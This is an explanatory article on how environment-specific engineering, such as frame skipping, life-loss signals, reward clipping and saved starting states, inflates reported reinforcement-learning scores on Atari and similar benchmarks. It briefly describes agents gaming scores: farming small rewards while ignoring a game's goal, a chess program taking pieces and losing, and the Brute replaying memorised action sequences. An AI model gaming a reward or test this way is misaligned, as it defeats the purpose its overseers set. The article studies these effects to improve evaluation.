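# How environment-specific engineering inflates claims of progress in reinforcement learning

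## What a reinforcement learning score measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Researchers usually judge a new method by the score it reaches after learning some video games or simulated robot tasks, and a score above the previous method's normally counts as progress. However, part of that score can come from the people who set up the experiment, who may know the game well and arrange the inputs, rewards or rules to suit it. Environment-specific engineering means any design choice that someone makes with knowledge of a particular game, simulator or task and would have to make again for a new one. Documented cases include Atari games, simulated robots, StarCraft, Dota 2, Minecraft and the software around language models that play games.

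### The formal task

The learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, reduces the interaction to three signals. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the current situation, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each possible action in each state.

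One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its state is the battery level, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the battery is low) go back to recharge. The robot gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if the battery runs out and somebody has to rescue it. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, so a good policy has to weigh the cans it could collect now against the risk of needing a rescue later.

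The formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) defines it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A single frame of a ball game does not meet this condition because it does not show which way the ball is moving. If the agent receives only such partial information, the task is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

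An episode is one run from start to finish, such as one play of a game, and the return is the total reward the agent collects from some point on. Most algorithms maximise a discounted return,

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁, R₂ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a maze that pays 1 at the exit. At γ = 0.99, a delay of 17 steps cuts the value of that reward to 0.84, and a delay of 200 steps cuts it to 0.13.

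The choice of γ also affects which policy is best, and the task itself doesn't determine the right value. Atari researchers avoid this problem when reporting results by using the undiscounted game score, even though they train agents to maximise a discounted one. There is an empirical reason for this, as *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) notes that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum.

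### The Arcade Learning Environment and the human-normalised score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with common scoring rules, which lets different groups compare methods. For years the standard benchmark for general game-playing agents was the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), software that lets a program play Atari 2600 console games. The program chooses from up to 18 joystick actions and receives the screen image at 60 frames per second. Its reward is the change in the game's score.

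Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built the Arcade Learning Environment to serve an old goal of artificial intelligence, general competency "without the need for domain-specific tailoring". Atari games suited this goal because they are varied, people find them interesting and hard, and independent designers made them, so AI researchers could not have shaped them to suit a favoured method. To guard against tailoring in their own experiments, Bellemare and colleagues chose their algorithms' settings on 5 games and tested on 50 others.

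The benchmark became famous through the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2015. DQN uses a neural network to estimate, from the screen image, how much future reward each action will bring. It trained for 200 million frames on each of 49 games, or about 38 days of continuous play per game.

Points in Pong and points in Breakout are not comparable, so the DQN team rescaled them. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, a post about the work, gives the formula for the human-normalised score:

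(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score).

A normalised score puts random play at 0 and a professional games tester at 1, or 100%. *Human-Level Control without Server-Grade Hardware* (Daley and Amato, 2021) reprints the raw scores used to calculate it. In Breakout, random play earns 1.7 points, the human 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score is (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or about 1,327%. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human earns 4,367 points and DQN earns none, so its normalised score is 0%.

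A human-normalized score depends on the gap between human and random play as much as on the agent's points. In Video Pinball, the human reference (17,298) is barely above random play (16,257), so DQN's 42,684 points become 2,539%. The human reference also differs from paper to paper. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) and Daley and Amato both credit their reference scores to Mnih and colleagues, but many of their human scores differ. For the five games below, the two papers agree on the random scores and DQN's points and differ only on the human scores.

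| Game | DQN's points | Human in Daley and Amato | DQN normalised | Human in the 2026 paper | DQN normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 401.2 | 31.8 | 1,327% | 30.5 | 1,387% |
| Pong | 18.9 | 9.3 | 132% | 14.6 | 112% |
| Boxing | 71.8 | 4.3 | 1,707% | 12.1 | 598% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,311 | 15,693 | 13% | 6,951.6 | 30% |
| Seaquest | 5,286 | 20,182 | 26% | 42,054.7 | 12% |

The measure still has some use, but "superhuman" means only that an agent scored higher than one tester did under one set of conditions. Two or three games can also account for most of an average over games.

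### From the formal task to the code

Researchers define their algorithms for a Markov decision process and then run them on software. Castro argues that they seldom specify how the software maps onto the decision process. For Atari, the code differs from the obvious mapping, in which the screen is the state, the joystick positions are the actions, and the emulator is the transition function. The agent interacts with the emulator through the ALE, which has its own options, and usually through another library, such as Gymnasium, Dopamine, CleanRL or Stable-Baselines3, which adds more.

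Under the usual settings, the emulator repeats each chosen action for four frames (frame skipping), so the agent decides 15 times a second instead of 60. The software then merges the last two of those frames by keeping the brighter value of each pixel, because the Atari hardware drew some objects only on every other frame. It stacks the four most recent merged images and passes the stack to the neural network. The state in the algorithm's equations is therefore a composite covering about a quarter of a second. Castro treats Atari as a partially observable process because the agent needs this stack to detect motion.

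Library defaults can also differ without anyone mentioning it. By default, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 treat each lost life as the end of a training episode, while Gymnasium and Dopamine end the episode only when the game is over. Two groups can therefore both report "DQN on Breakout" after training on different tasks. Castro's runs show that this setting alone can change results substantially.

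### Where the designer's knowledge enters

Someone who knows the environment can influence the score at seven points.

- What the agent observes. A simulator holds far more variables than an agent needs, and a designer can select and transform the useful ones.
- Which actions it has, and how often it acts. Most libraries give the agent only the joystick positions that do something in the game at hand, which in Phoenix means 8 actions instead of 18. Pong and Breakout originally used a continuous paddle, which the ALE reduces to a few discrete moves.
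- The reward. DQN clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so 1 point and 1,000 points look the same to the learner. Designers may also add rewards for intermediate steps, known as reward shaping. Sutton and Barto advise against it: a chess program that earns reward for taking pieces may learn to take pieces and lose the game.
- When an episode ends, whether at the loss of a life, at the end of the game or after a time limit.
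- Which situations it trains on. DQN's designers began each Atari episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, because the console is deterministic and every game would otherwise open identically. Others start training from saved positions, or order the tasks from easy to hard.
- The hyperparameters, meaning settings of the learning algorithm that someone fixes before training, such as the learning rate. A researcher can choose one set for all games or search for the best set in each.
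- The rules of evaluation: how long the agent trains, which games count, and where test episodes begin.

Starting conditions can greatly change an algorithm's score. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports DQN's results both when the game begins with idle actions and when the agent takes over from a point in a human's game. From the first condition to the second, DQN's score falls from 70% of the human level to slightly below random play in Asterix, but rises from 246% to 685% in Assault. Castro also found that the ranking of DQN against Rainbow, a later algorithm that builds on it, can change dramatically with the subset of games.

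Time limits have a similar effect in Mountain Car, a small problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The best policy takes roughly 80 to 120 steps. Early versions had no short time limit, and a typical learner needed a few thousand steps to get out the first time. A later, widely used version cuts off every episode at 200 steps and returns the car to the start. In an earlier draft of their guide, Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm under limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps. The short limit made its average look much better and its runs much more alike. They use the term "problem adaptation" for making a problem easier so that modern algorithms avoid its difficulties.

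*Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL* (2024) measured the effect of several of these choices on simulated robot tasks from IsaacGymEnvs by removing task-specific design choices one at a time. On one task the fully engineered version scored 7,554. The score fell to 5,237 with a sparse reward, which is given only for the outcome, and to 5,735 with a single starting position. It fell to 705 without early termination, which ends hopeless attempts, to 67 with unprocessed actions, and to 0 with unprocessed observations. Reward shaping gets most of the attention, but on this task early termination and the processing of actions and observations each had a much larger effect. The effects vary by task, and on another a single starting position raised the score slightly, from −45 to −17. People still make most of these choices by hand. *A General Approach of Automated Environment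 Design* (2025) reviews earlier studies of observations, actions, rewards and episode endings, and credits only one of those studies with an algorithm that searches for good observations automatically.

### Two claims that one score can support

Suppose an agent scores 400 points in Breakout. Someone may conclude that this system can play Breakout, or that this method can learn many tasks, of which Breakout is one example. These two conclusions from the same score need different evidence.

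Patterson and colleagues similarly distinguish demonstrations of engineered systems from scientific studies, and they consider both valuable but harmful "when conflated". They compare an agent to one rat in a maze, and an algorithm with all its hyperparameters fixed to a subspecies of rat. One fast rat shows that a rat can run this maze, but learning about the subspecies requires many rats, and researchers are usually interested in how the rats learn rather than in the maze. They describe early landmarks such as TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the 1990s, as demonstrations without strong scientific claims.

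When a claim is about a system, engineering fitted to the task is legitimate, and often it is the job itself. Anyone who wants a robot to sort parcels should use whatever they know about parcels. Castro's list of deployed applications includes Lyft's system for matching drivers with riders, which its engineers reported took extensive engineering, realistic simulators and parameter tuning. But the task must still be the original one, which a 200-step Mountain Car arguably is not, and the score must reflect what people mean by doing the task. Machado and colleagues point out that in some Atari games an agent can score points by collecting small rewards over and over while ignoring what a human player would regard as the goal.

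The claim about a method is much more fragile. If a person studied Breakout and chose the action set, the episode endings and the learning rate to suit it, that work helped produce the 400 points. Someone who applies the method to a new game has to do the work again. The published score then overstates what the method will do, and nobody can tell from the score by how much.

It is debatable which design choices count as environment-specific, since every experiment contains some human knowledge. A fixed frame skip of four reflects knowledge of Atari, but not of any one game. Reward clipping discards information, but it lets one set of hyperparameters work across games whose scores differ by orders of magnitude, and DQN used one set for all 49 games. This is evidence that DQN is general across Atari games, but much weaker evidence about other environments. Machado and colleagues recommend that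 only the end of the game, not a game-specific signal, should end an episode, and that researchers return to tuning on some games and testing on others. They concede that the ideal test, on entirely novel problems, is impractical. The standard suite has about 60 games, so there is a continuing risk that methods overfit to them. By 2017, some researchers were choosing hyperparameters on the whole suite and others were choosing them separately for each game. Eight years later, Castro wrote that separating tuning games from test games had become even less common.

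## Frame skipping and life-loss signals in Atari games

The case for DQN as a general method rested on its single set of hyperparameters, but its code also contained choices that Volodymyr Mnih's team had made with Atari in mind. The code skipped, merged and stacked frames, clipped rewards, shrank each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels and, during training, marked the end of an episode whenever the player lost a life. Other researchers have since measured the effect of changing several of these settings, and much of this work concerns the frame skip and the life-loss signal. In some games, either one can change the score by a factor of three.

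### DQN's preprocessing

Mnih's team explained in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), their first paper on DQN, that they skipped frames to save time. Running the emulator for one frame takes much less computing than choosing an action, so an agent that chooses on every fourth frame can play roughly four times as many games in the same time.

"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" used a skip of 4 in six of its seven games. It used a skip of 3 in Space Invaders, because the lasers blink at a rate that makes them invisible to an agent that sees only every fourth frame. The paper reported this as the only hyperparameter that differed between games, but its conclusion still describes the results as coming "with no adjustment of the architecture or hyperparameters". The exception did little to help the paper's main claim, because Space Invaders was the only one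 of the seven games in which DQN did not beat every earlier method. DQN's best episode there scored 1,075 points, against 1,720 for HNEAT, which evolves neural networks and used a hand-built object detector.

By 2015 the team was merging neighbouring frames, which keeps blinking objects visible. This more general fix let them use a skip of 4 in all 49 games, including Space Invaders, but it was still specific to the Atari console.

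Reward clipping is another choice applied to every game. In the 2013 version, every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1 during training, while the reported scores still came from the unmodified games. Machado and colleagues describe earlier agents that evened out the scores in a different way, dividing every reward by the size of the first non-zero reward in the game on the assumption that the first reward is typical.

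Clipping makes the agent optimise the number of rewards instead of the number of points, so it would choose two targets worth 10 points each over one worth 1,000. Mnih's team acknowledged that this could hurt performance. Because clipping can lower a reported score as well as raise it, it is a poor example of inflation. It does show how knowledge about a benchmark can enter the learning problem, since clipping only seems sensible to a designer who knows that the games score on very different scales.

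### Why fewer decisions make a game easier to learn

The frame skip sets how often the agent acts and how many decisions make up a game.

| Frame skip | Time between decisions | Decisions in 18,000 frames (5 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/60 second | 18,000 |
| 4 | 1/15 second | 4,500 |
| 20 | 1/3 second | 900 |
| 60 | 1 second | 300 |
| 180 | 3 seconds | 100 |

Shorter sequences are easier to learn from. DQN updates its estimate for one decision using its estimate for the next, so information about a reward spreads backwards one decision at a time. If a shot takes one second to hit its target, that information has to pass through 60 decisions at a skip of 1, but only 15 at a skip of 4.

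Discounting adds to the effect. DQN multiplies future rewards by 0.99 per decision, not per frame. At a skip of 4, a reward 10 seconds away is 150 decisions away and keeps 22% of its value. At a skip of 1, it is 600 decisions away and keeps 0.2%. An agent with a longer skip therefore effectively plans further ahead with the same discount factor.

The price is control. Between decisions the agent cannot react to anything, and the best policy under a long skip may be much worse than the best policy without one. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the trade is worth making. They measure how badly a task punishes repetition by a quantity they call the price of inertia:

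Δ = the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, aa).

Here Q*(s, a) is the return from taking action a once and playing perfectly afterwards, and Q*(s, aa) is the return from taking it twice before playing perfectly. Δ is therefore the most return the agent can lose from one unwanted repetition. It is small in a task where the agent can undo a mistake, and large in one where an extra step leads over a cliff.

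Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues then bound two losses, writing d for the frame skip and γ for the discount factor per frame. Having to repeat each action d times lowers the best achievable return by at most

Δ(1 − γᵈ⁻¹) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᵈ)).

The other loss comes from imperfect learning. An agent whose value estimates are wrong by up to ε, and which always picks the action that looks best, can lose at most

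2εγᵈ / (1 − γᵈ).

With γ = 0.99 and no skipping, the first loss is zero and the second can reach 198ε. At a skip of 4, the first can reach 75Δ, but the second can reach only 49ε. For the same ε, the bound on total loss is lower with the skip whenever Δ is less than about 2ε. Skipping therefore helps when the agent's estimates are poor and repeating an action does little harm, which is roughly the situation of a neural network early in training on many Atari games. Because these are worst-case bounds, they explain why a skip can help but cannot predict how much it will help in a given game. Unlike DQN, the analysis also discounts by game time, so the gain does not depend on making the agent more far-sighted.

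Their experiments fit the theory. In a small grid world with pits, they computed the best achievable return exactly and found that it fell steadily as the skip grew. But a learning agent with crude value estimates did best with a skip above 1. In Acrobot, where a simulated two-link pendulum has to swing its tip above a given height, the best skip after 8,000 episodes was 3, even though they had tuned the other hyperparameters for a skip of 1.

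The largest effect came in Half Field Offense, a simulated soccer game, where one defender learned in two-against-two matches. Without skipping, the defender improved only modestly on random play. With a skip of 32, it outperformed a defender from Helios, the team that won the RoboCup robot soccer competition in 2010 and 2012. Part of the benefit came from exploration, since even a defender that acted at random stopped the attack in 15% of episodes with a skip of 128, compared with 10% without skipping.

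These results show that frame skipping is a legitimate technique with a sound explanation, but also that the choice of skip makes it harder to judge a method. The best skip was 3 in one task and about 32 in another, and the researchers found both by trying several values.

### Choosing the skip for each game

Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) did this search for Atari in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*. They trained agents by neuroevolution, which tests a population of neural networks and breeds from the best. Their version, Enforced Sub-populations (ESP), evolves individual neurons. The networks received a list of objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. The researchers trained them on six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180, where 0 means a new decision on every frame. They averaged five runs for each of the 24 combinations of game and skip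 and reported the best skip in each game.

The table lists their scores alongside those of HNEAT, which used no frame skipping and stopped after 150 generations, and the best single-episode scores of the 2013 version of DQN.

| Game | Best skip | ESP, 150 generations | ESP, 200 generations | HNEAT, 150 generations | DQN, best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,663 | 1,737 | 5,184 |
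| Breakout | 0 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 43.6 | 225 |
| Pong | 0 | 13.8 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 2,020 | 3,380 | 2,165 | 4,500 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,218 | 2,258 | 2,508 | 1,740 |
| Space Invaders | 60 (20 at 150 generations) | 1,835 | 1,912 | 1,481 | 1,075 |

Within ESP, the skip mattered a lot. Pong and Breakout need fine movements to meet the ball, and in Breakout agents with a skip of 180 always scored 0. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the best agents chose an action only once every three seconds. Braylan and colleagues suggest that long skips free the network from learning what to do in the skipped frames and lead to more varied behaviour in the population. They also give a good argument for skipping in general, which is that a long skip rules out strategies that depend on superhuman reflexes, such as those earlier programs had found in Bowling, Video Pinball and other games.

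The comparison with other methods is weaker. Braylan and colleagues reported state-of-the-art results in Space Invaders and Q*bert. However, after 150 generations ESP led HNEAT only in Space Invaders, and it took the lead in Q*bert only in the extra 50 generations. The Q*bert comparison with DQN also set ESP's best episode so far in each run against DQN's average over many games, which their table gave as 1,952. DQN's best episode reached 4,500 points, well above ESP's 3,380. Only the Space Invaders result holds up against both HNEAT and DQN, and it relied on picking the best of four frame skips after seeing the scores, which would mean training four times in any new game.

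The best frame skip for Seaquest also depends on the learning algorithm. A long skip helped neuroevolution but hurt DQN, which scored 1,707 points with a fixed skip of 20 and 5,450 with the usual 4 in *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (Lakshminarayanan, Sharma and Ravindran, 2016).

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubled the number of actions so that the agent could choose to hold each joystick position for either 4 frames or 20. This agent scored 10,458 in Seaquest, 2,796 in Space Invaders (against 1,189 for a fixed skip of 4) and 3,114 in Alien (against 2,085). In Seaquest, it chose the 20-frame version of an action about 70% of the time. The same pair of skips was used in all three games, so this method requires less knowledge of each game than Braylan and colleagues' search does.

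However, they measured training in decisions. By the end of training, their agent picked the long version 70% of the time, so it covered about 15 frames per decision, while its competitor covered 4. Some of the improvement may come from this extra experience. Machado and colleagues recommend counting every frame, including the skipped ones, because the algorithm's designer chooses the time scale on which the agent acts. Under this rule, 200 million frames of training contain 50 million decisions at a skip of 4 and 10 million at a skip of 20.

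This sensitivity persisted as the software matured. In 2025, Castro trained DQN with different frame skips and numbers of stacked frames on a standard subset of five games, using five seeds per setting, and found that both choices had a big effect on performance. Early ALE experiments used a skip of 5, and 4 became the norm because DQN used it. When two papers use different frame skips, a difference between their scores is weak evidence of a difference between their algorithms.

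### What the life-loss signal does to the learning target

DQN learns by comparing its current estimate with a target. If r is the reward just received and s′ is the next state, the target for an ordinary step is

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. If the step ended the episode, nothing comes afterwards, and the target is simply r. A terminal flag stored with each step tells the learner which formula to use. The life-loss signal sets this flag when the player loses a life, although the game goes on.

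Suppose that in Breakout the ball is about to fall past the paddle. Moving left saves it, staying still loses a life, and neither action scores a point at that moment. The network estimates that play from either next state is worth about 5 points, because the game serves a new ball after a miss. Without the life-loss flag, both targets are 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so the learner has no reason to prefer saving the ball. With the flag, the target for staying still drops to 0 while the target for moving left remains 4.95, which gives the learner a strong reason to save the ball one step before the loss.

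In principle, an agent could learn to avoid losing lives without a life-loss signal, since each lost life leaves it less time to score. But it only misses out on that score after its last life is gone. If the remaining lives last a minute, the agent makes 900 decisions in that time at a frame skip of 4, and discounting multiplies the missed score by 0.99^900, or about 0.0001. The game's own rewards help little, as the earlier Breakout example suggests, because most Atari games don't penalize dying.

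The life-loss signal discourages dying because most Atari games give only positive rewards, so a future worth zero is the worst possible outcome. In a game full of penalties, the same signal would make an early death look attractive.

Designers can implement the life-loss signal in two ways. In one, the software ends the episode and resets the game, so the agent trains only on first lives and may rarely see the later stages. In the other, the game continues with the next life, and the loss is flagged only in the learner's stored data. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2025) calls this second version "life information" and stresses that it differs from resetting the episode. This version gives the agent a negative signal for dying and still lets it practise the later parts of the game. DQN appears to use it too. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018), a paper on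 Google's software library of that name, describes DQN's heuristic as adding artificial boundaries to the replay memory, the store of past steps that DQN learns from.

DQN used the life-loss signal only during training. Evaluation games ran until the agent lost its last life, so a higher score meant that the agent played the whole game better.

### Evidence on the size of the effect

Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) tried to reproduce DQN in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* and concluded that the life-loss signal, which Mnih's paper had mentioned only briefly, was essential for reaching the published performance. With the signal, their version scored 19.7 in Pong (against 18.9 in the original), 339 in Breakout (against 401) and 6,309 in Seaquest (against 5,286).

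Roderick and colleagues also trained DQN without the life-loss signal on two games. In Breakout, the agent with the signal learned much faster. The agent without it reached a similar level about halfway through training, though with far more variable scores. In Seaquest, which has longer episodes and many more moving objects, the agent with the signal stayed well ahead throughout. The evidence covers only two games, and DQN's learning curves are noisy. They note that a Breakout agent averaging over 400 points may drop to about 200 after further training. The lasting gap in Seaquest is therefore more convincing than the difference in Breakout.

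Roderick and colleagues defend the life-loss signal as reasonable, since many people know that losing a life is bad the first time they play, and they find it hard to imagine a situation in which the best policy would be to lose one. They also raise two objections. First, after a lost life in Breakout, the next "episode" begins with however many bricks the agent had left standing, so the starting states depend on how well the agent has been playing, and the process is no longer Markovian. Second, the signal is strong extra information that designers will often lack when they move to real robots or open-ended video games. Even within Atari it was not always readily available. The ALE stores the number of remaining lives, but the interface that Roderick and colleagues used did not pass it on, so they had to modify the software.

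Machado and colleagues accept that agents often struggle to learn what losing a life means when episodes end only at game over. But they object to game-specific signals in general and doubt that the life-loss signal helps, citing a 2016 finding by Bellemare and colleagues that it can make an agent worse. Castro and colleagues attribute this to the agent being unable to learn the true consequences of losing a life. For example, if an agent with three lives could lose one to reach a large bonus, the signal teaches it that it will get no reward after the death. In their own runs with the Dopamine library, though, the signal improved performance in some of the simpler games.

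Castro and colleagues' comparison, averaged over five runs, also showed that switching between the two definitions of an episode could change reported scores dramatically, but less so for DQN than for its successors. This is a problem for rankings because the gap between two algorithms depends on the episode definition even when both use the same one.

The published papers on DQN and three of its best-known successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN, all ended training episodes when the agent lost a life, so they are consistent on this point. Castro and colleagues also ran all four agents under Dopamine's default settings, which end episodes only at game over and use sticky actions, a rule that makes the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. In Seaquest, C51 led by a wide margin under the published settings, but IQN led under the defaults. In Space Invaders, the order stayed the same. Several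 settings changed at once, including how often the agents act at random, so the change in Seaquest cannot be attributed to the life-loss signal alone.

CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, the two libraries in Castro's comparison that turn on the life-loss signal by default, also press the fire button at the start of an episode in games that stay frozen until the player fires. This small piece of built-in game knowledge spares the agent from having to discover how to begin.

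Clark and colleagues report the clearest numbers. Their agent, Beyond the Rainbow (BTR), adds six later improvements to Rainbow. They trained it for 200 million frames on five games, with and without life information, and averaged each result over three seeds.

| Game | BTR without life information | BTR with life information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 | 2.6 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 | 1.0 |
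| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 | 1.0 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 | 1.4 |
| Q*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 | 3.0 |
| Interquartile mean, human-normalised | 7.74 | 12.18 | 1.6 |

The interquartile mean discards the highest and lowest quarter of the results and averages the rest, which here are the middle three of five games. It rose by 57% with no change to the algorithm. The gain was concentrated in Battle Zone, Q*bert and Phoenix. The score in Double Dunk, a basketball game, did not change, as expected for a game without lives. Clark and colleagues conclude that results with life information are not comparable to those without it.

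A 57% gain is large compared with the differences that researchers usually publish as progress. In the same paper's comparison on these five games, the full version of Rainbow reached an interquartile mean of 3.58, and a faster variant published in 2021 by Schmidt and Schmied reached 4.07, a gain of 14%. Clark and colleagues name the 2021 work as one that passes life information to the agent. That signal alone could account for a gap of this size, but these figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

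### Who still uses the signal

Some researchers kept training with the life-loss signal after the 2017 recommendation against it. Besides Schmidt and Schmied's agent, Clark and colleagues name PQN, a 2024 algorithm designed for very fast GPU training, as one that uses the signal. BTR's own headline results don't use it. Anyone who builds on CleanRL or Stable-Baselines3 and keeps the default settings also trains with the signal, whether or not their paper says so.

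Clark and colleagues' comparison of BTR with PQN shows how to handle the problem. PQN's published results used life information and 400 million frames, and its interquartile mean on the five games was 3.86. BTR's standard score, without life information, was 7.74, about twice as high. Clark and colleagues re-ran BTR with life information, still for only 200 million frames, and got 12.18, more than three times PQN's score. In this case, the mismatch had understated their own method's advantage. (PQN remains much faster: it trained in 2 hours on the same type of processor that needed 22 hours for BTR.) The re-run took extra training, but it let them compare the algorithms under the same life-information setting.

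### One setting for every game

Using one setting for every game can be defended as a general choice. That defence covers DQN's reward clipping and its frame skip of 4. It does not cover the skip of 3 in Space Invaders, a small exception that the DQN team disclosed, or the separate skip that Braylan and colleagues used for each game.

The same defence only partly covers the life-loss signal. The rule is the same for every Atari game, but it relies on a life counter that somebody has to extract from each one, and it means nothing in games without lives, such as Double Dunk. Outside Atari, the rule counts as environment-specific.

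Clark and colleagues moved BTR from Atari to three Nintendo Wii games with few changes to the algorithm. They kept the frame skip of 4 but built new success and failure signals for each game from values in the console's memory. In Super Mario Galaxy, the agent received a reward of 1 for gaining a life and −1 for losing one. Mario Kart has no lives to lose in a race, so they ended the episode with a reward of −10 if the agent's speed stayed below 65 km/h for more than 80 frames. In Mortal Kombat, the agent received the same penalty when its health reached zero.

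## Montezuma's Revenge: memorised actions, demonstrations and saved states

Frame skips and life-loss signals mostly change the scores of agents that already earn points, but DQN earned none in Montezuma's Revenge. Progress there seemed to need better exploration, or trying unfamiliar actions and places to find out whether they lead to reward. Published scores rose from 0 in 2015 to over 1.7 million in 2020, but the agents trained under very different conditions. Some started from saved positions in the game, one followed the course of a human's recorded play, and the highest scores depended on features that researchers wrote for this game.

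### Why the game is hard

The game has three levels of 24 rooms each. The first reward is a key in the opening room. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the agent must do to get it: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down a second ladder, jump to avoid an enemy and climb a third ladder. None of these steps earns points.

In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each stage on the way to it. If an agent acting at random had a 1 in 10 chance at each of five stages, it would get the key on average once in 100,000 attempts. They report that, in practice, random actions earn a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN explores by the ε-greedy rule, which picks a random action with a small probability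 ε and otherwise the action with the highest estimated value. Until the agent has found some reward, those estimates give it no useful direction.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) made the case for the game as a test of exploration. Its method pays the agent extra for seeing something unfamiliar:

training reward = game reward + β × bonus,

where β sets the weight of the bonus. In a small problem the bonus could be 1/√N, where N is the number of earlier visits to a state. Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so the method estimates N from a model that predicts how likely each screen is. If the model gives a screen the probability ρ now and would give it ρ′ after seeing it once more, the "pseudo-count" is

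N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

Suppose the model estimates probabilities by counting, and this screen has appeared once in the 100 screens so far. Then ρ = 1/100, ρ′ = 2/101 and N is exactly 1. When a screen is familiar, one more appearance hardly changes its probability, so N is large and the bonus is small.

After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms and the agent without it had seen two. The paper called this "a strong indicator of the usefulness of pseudo-counts for exploration". Many later researchers also treated success in this one game as evidence about exploration in general.

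### The Brute and sticky actions

An agent can get a high Atari score without exploring well. Because the emulator is deterministic, the agent can stumble on one good game and repeat its joystick movements to get the same score. Such a fixed sequence of actions, played without looking at the state of the game, is called an open-loop policy.

To demonstrate the problem, Machado and colleagues used the Brute, an algorithm that some of them had designed to exploit it. The Brute stores every sequence of actions and observations it has experienced as a path in a tree. Because the game is deterministic, it needs to follow a path only once to learn the total reward. It works backwards from the ends of the paths to find the best one so far, then follows it, occasionally taking a random action that may lead to a better one. It treats every history as a separate state, so it cannot apply what it learned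 on one screen to a similar screen. Even so, in a 2015 comparison under a different protocol, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy is a rule called sticky actions. At each frame, the emulator executes

- the action the agent has just chosen, with probability 0.75, or
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability 0.25.

The resulting delays are short. The chance that a new action arrives three or more frames late is 0.25³, or 1.6%. But a memorised sequence needs exact timing throughout. If it changes action 100 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion.

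Machado and colleagues trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames on five games, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

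With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix, while DQN lost 11%. DQN's scores barely changed in the other four games, so sticky actions did not make the games much harder for an agent that responds to what is on the screen. The Brute had beaten DQN in only two games without sticky actions, but a table of deterministic results would not have distinguished those two wins from real learning.

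Machado and colleagues found DQN's random number of idle actions at the start of each game an inadequate safeguard, because the game is still deterministic afterwards. In Freeway, the idle actions have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would be harsher than necessary, since in Q*bert, for example, a single wrong jump takes the player off the pyramid. Sticky actions sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead, so an agent that releases the joystick before landing will probably be safe.

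### Training from one recorded game

Salimans and Chen avoided most of the exploration problem by letting their agent start from positions in a recorded game. They played one game of about 15 minutes, using a tool that let them rewind and correct mistakes, and scored 71,500 points. Training began near the end of this recording, where the agent only had to match the points the human scored from there on. Once at least 20% of its attempts did so, the software moved the starting point slightly earlier, repeating this until the agent was playing from the beginning. The agent was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the game score and got no reward for copying the human.

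A toy problem in their paper shows why this helps. An agent must choose correctly between two actions N times in a row, and any mistake sends it back to the start. Learning from the start takes on the order of 2^N steps, because the agent has to find the whole sequence by luck. If it starts one step from the end, then two, and so on, learning takes on the order of N² steps. For N = 20, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million.

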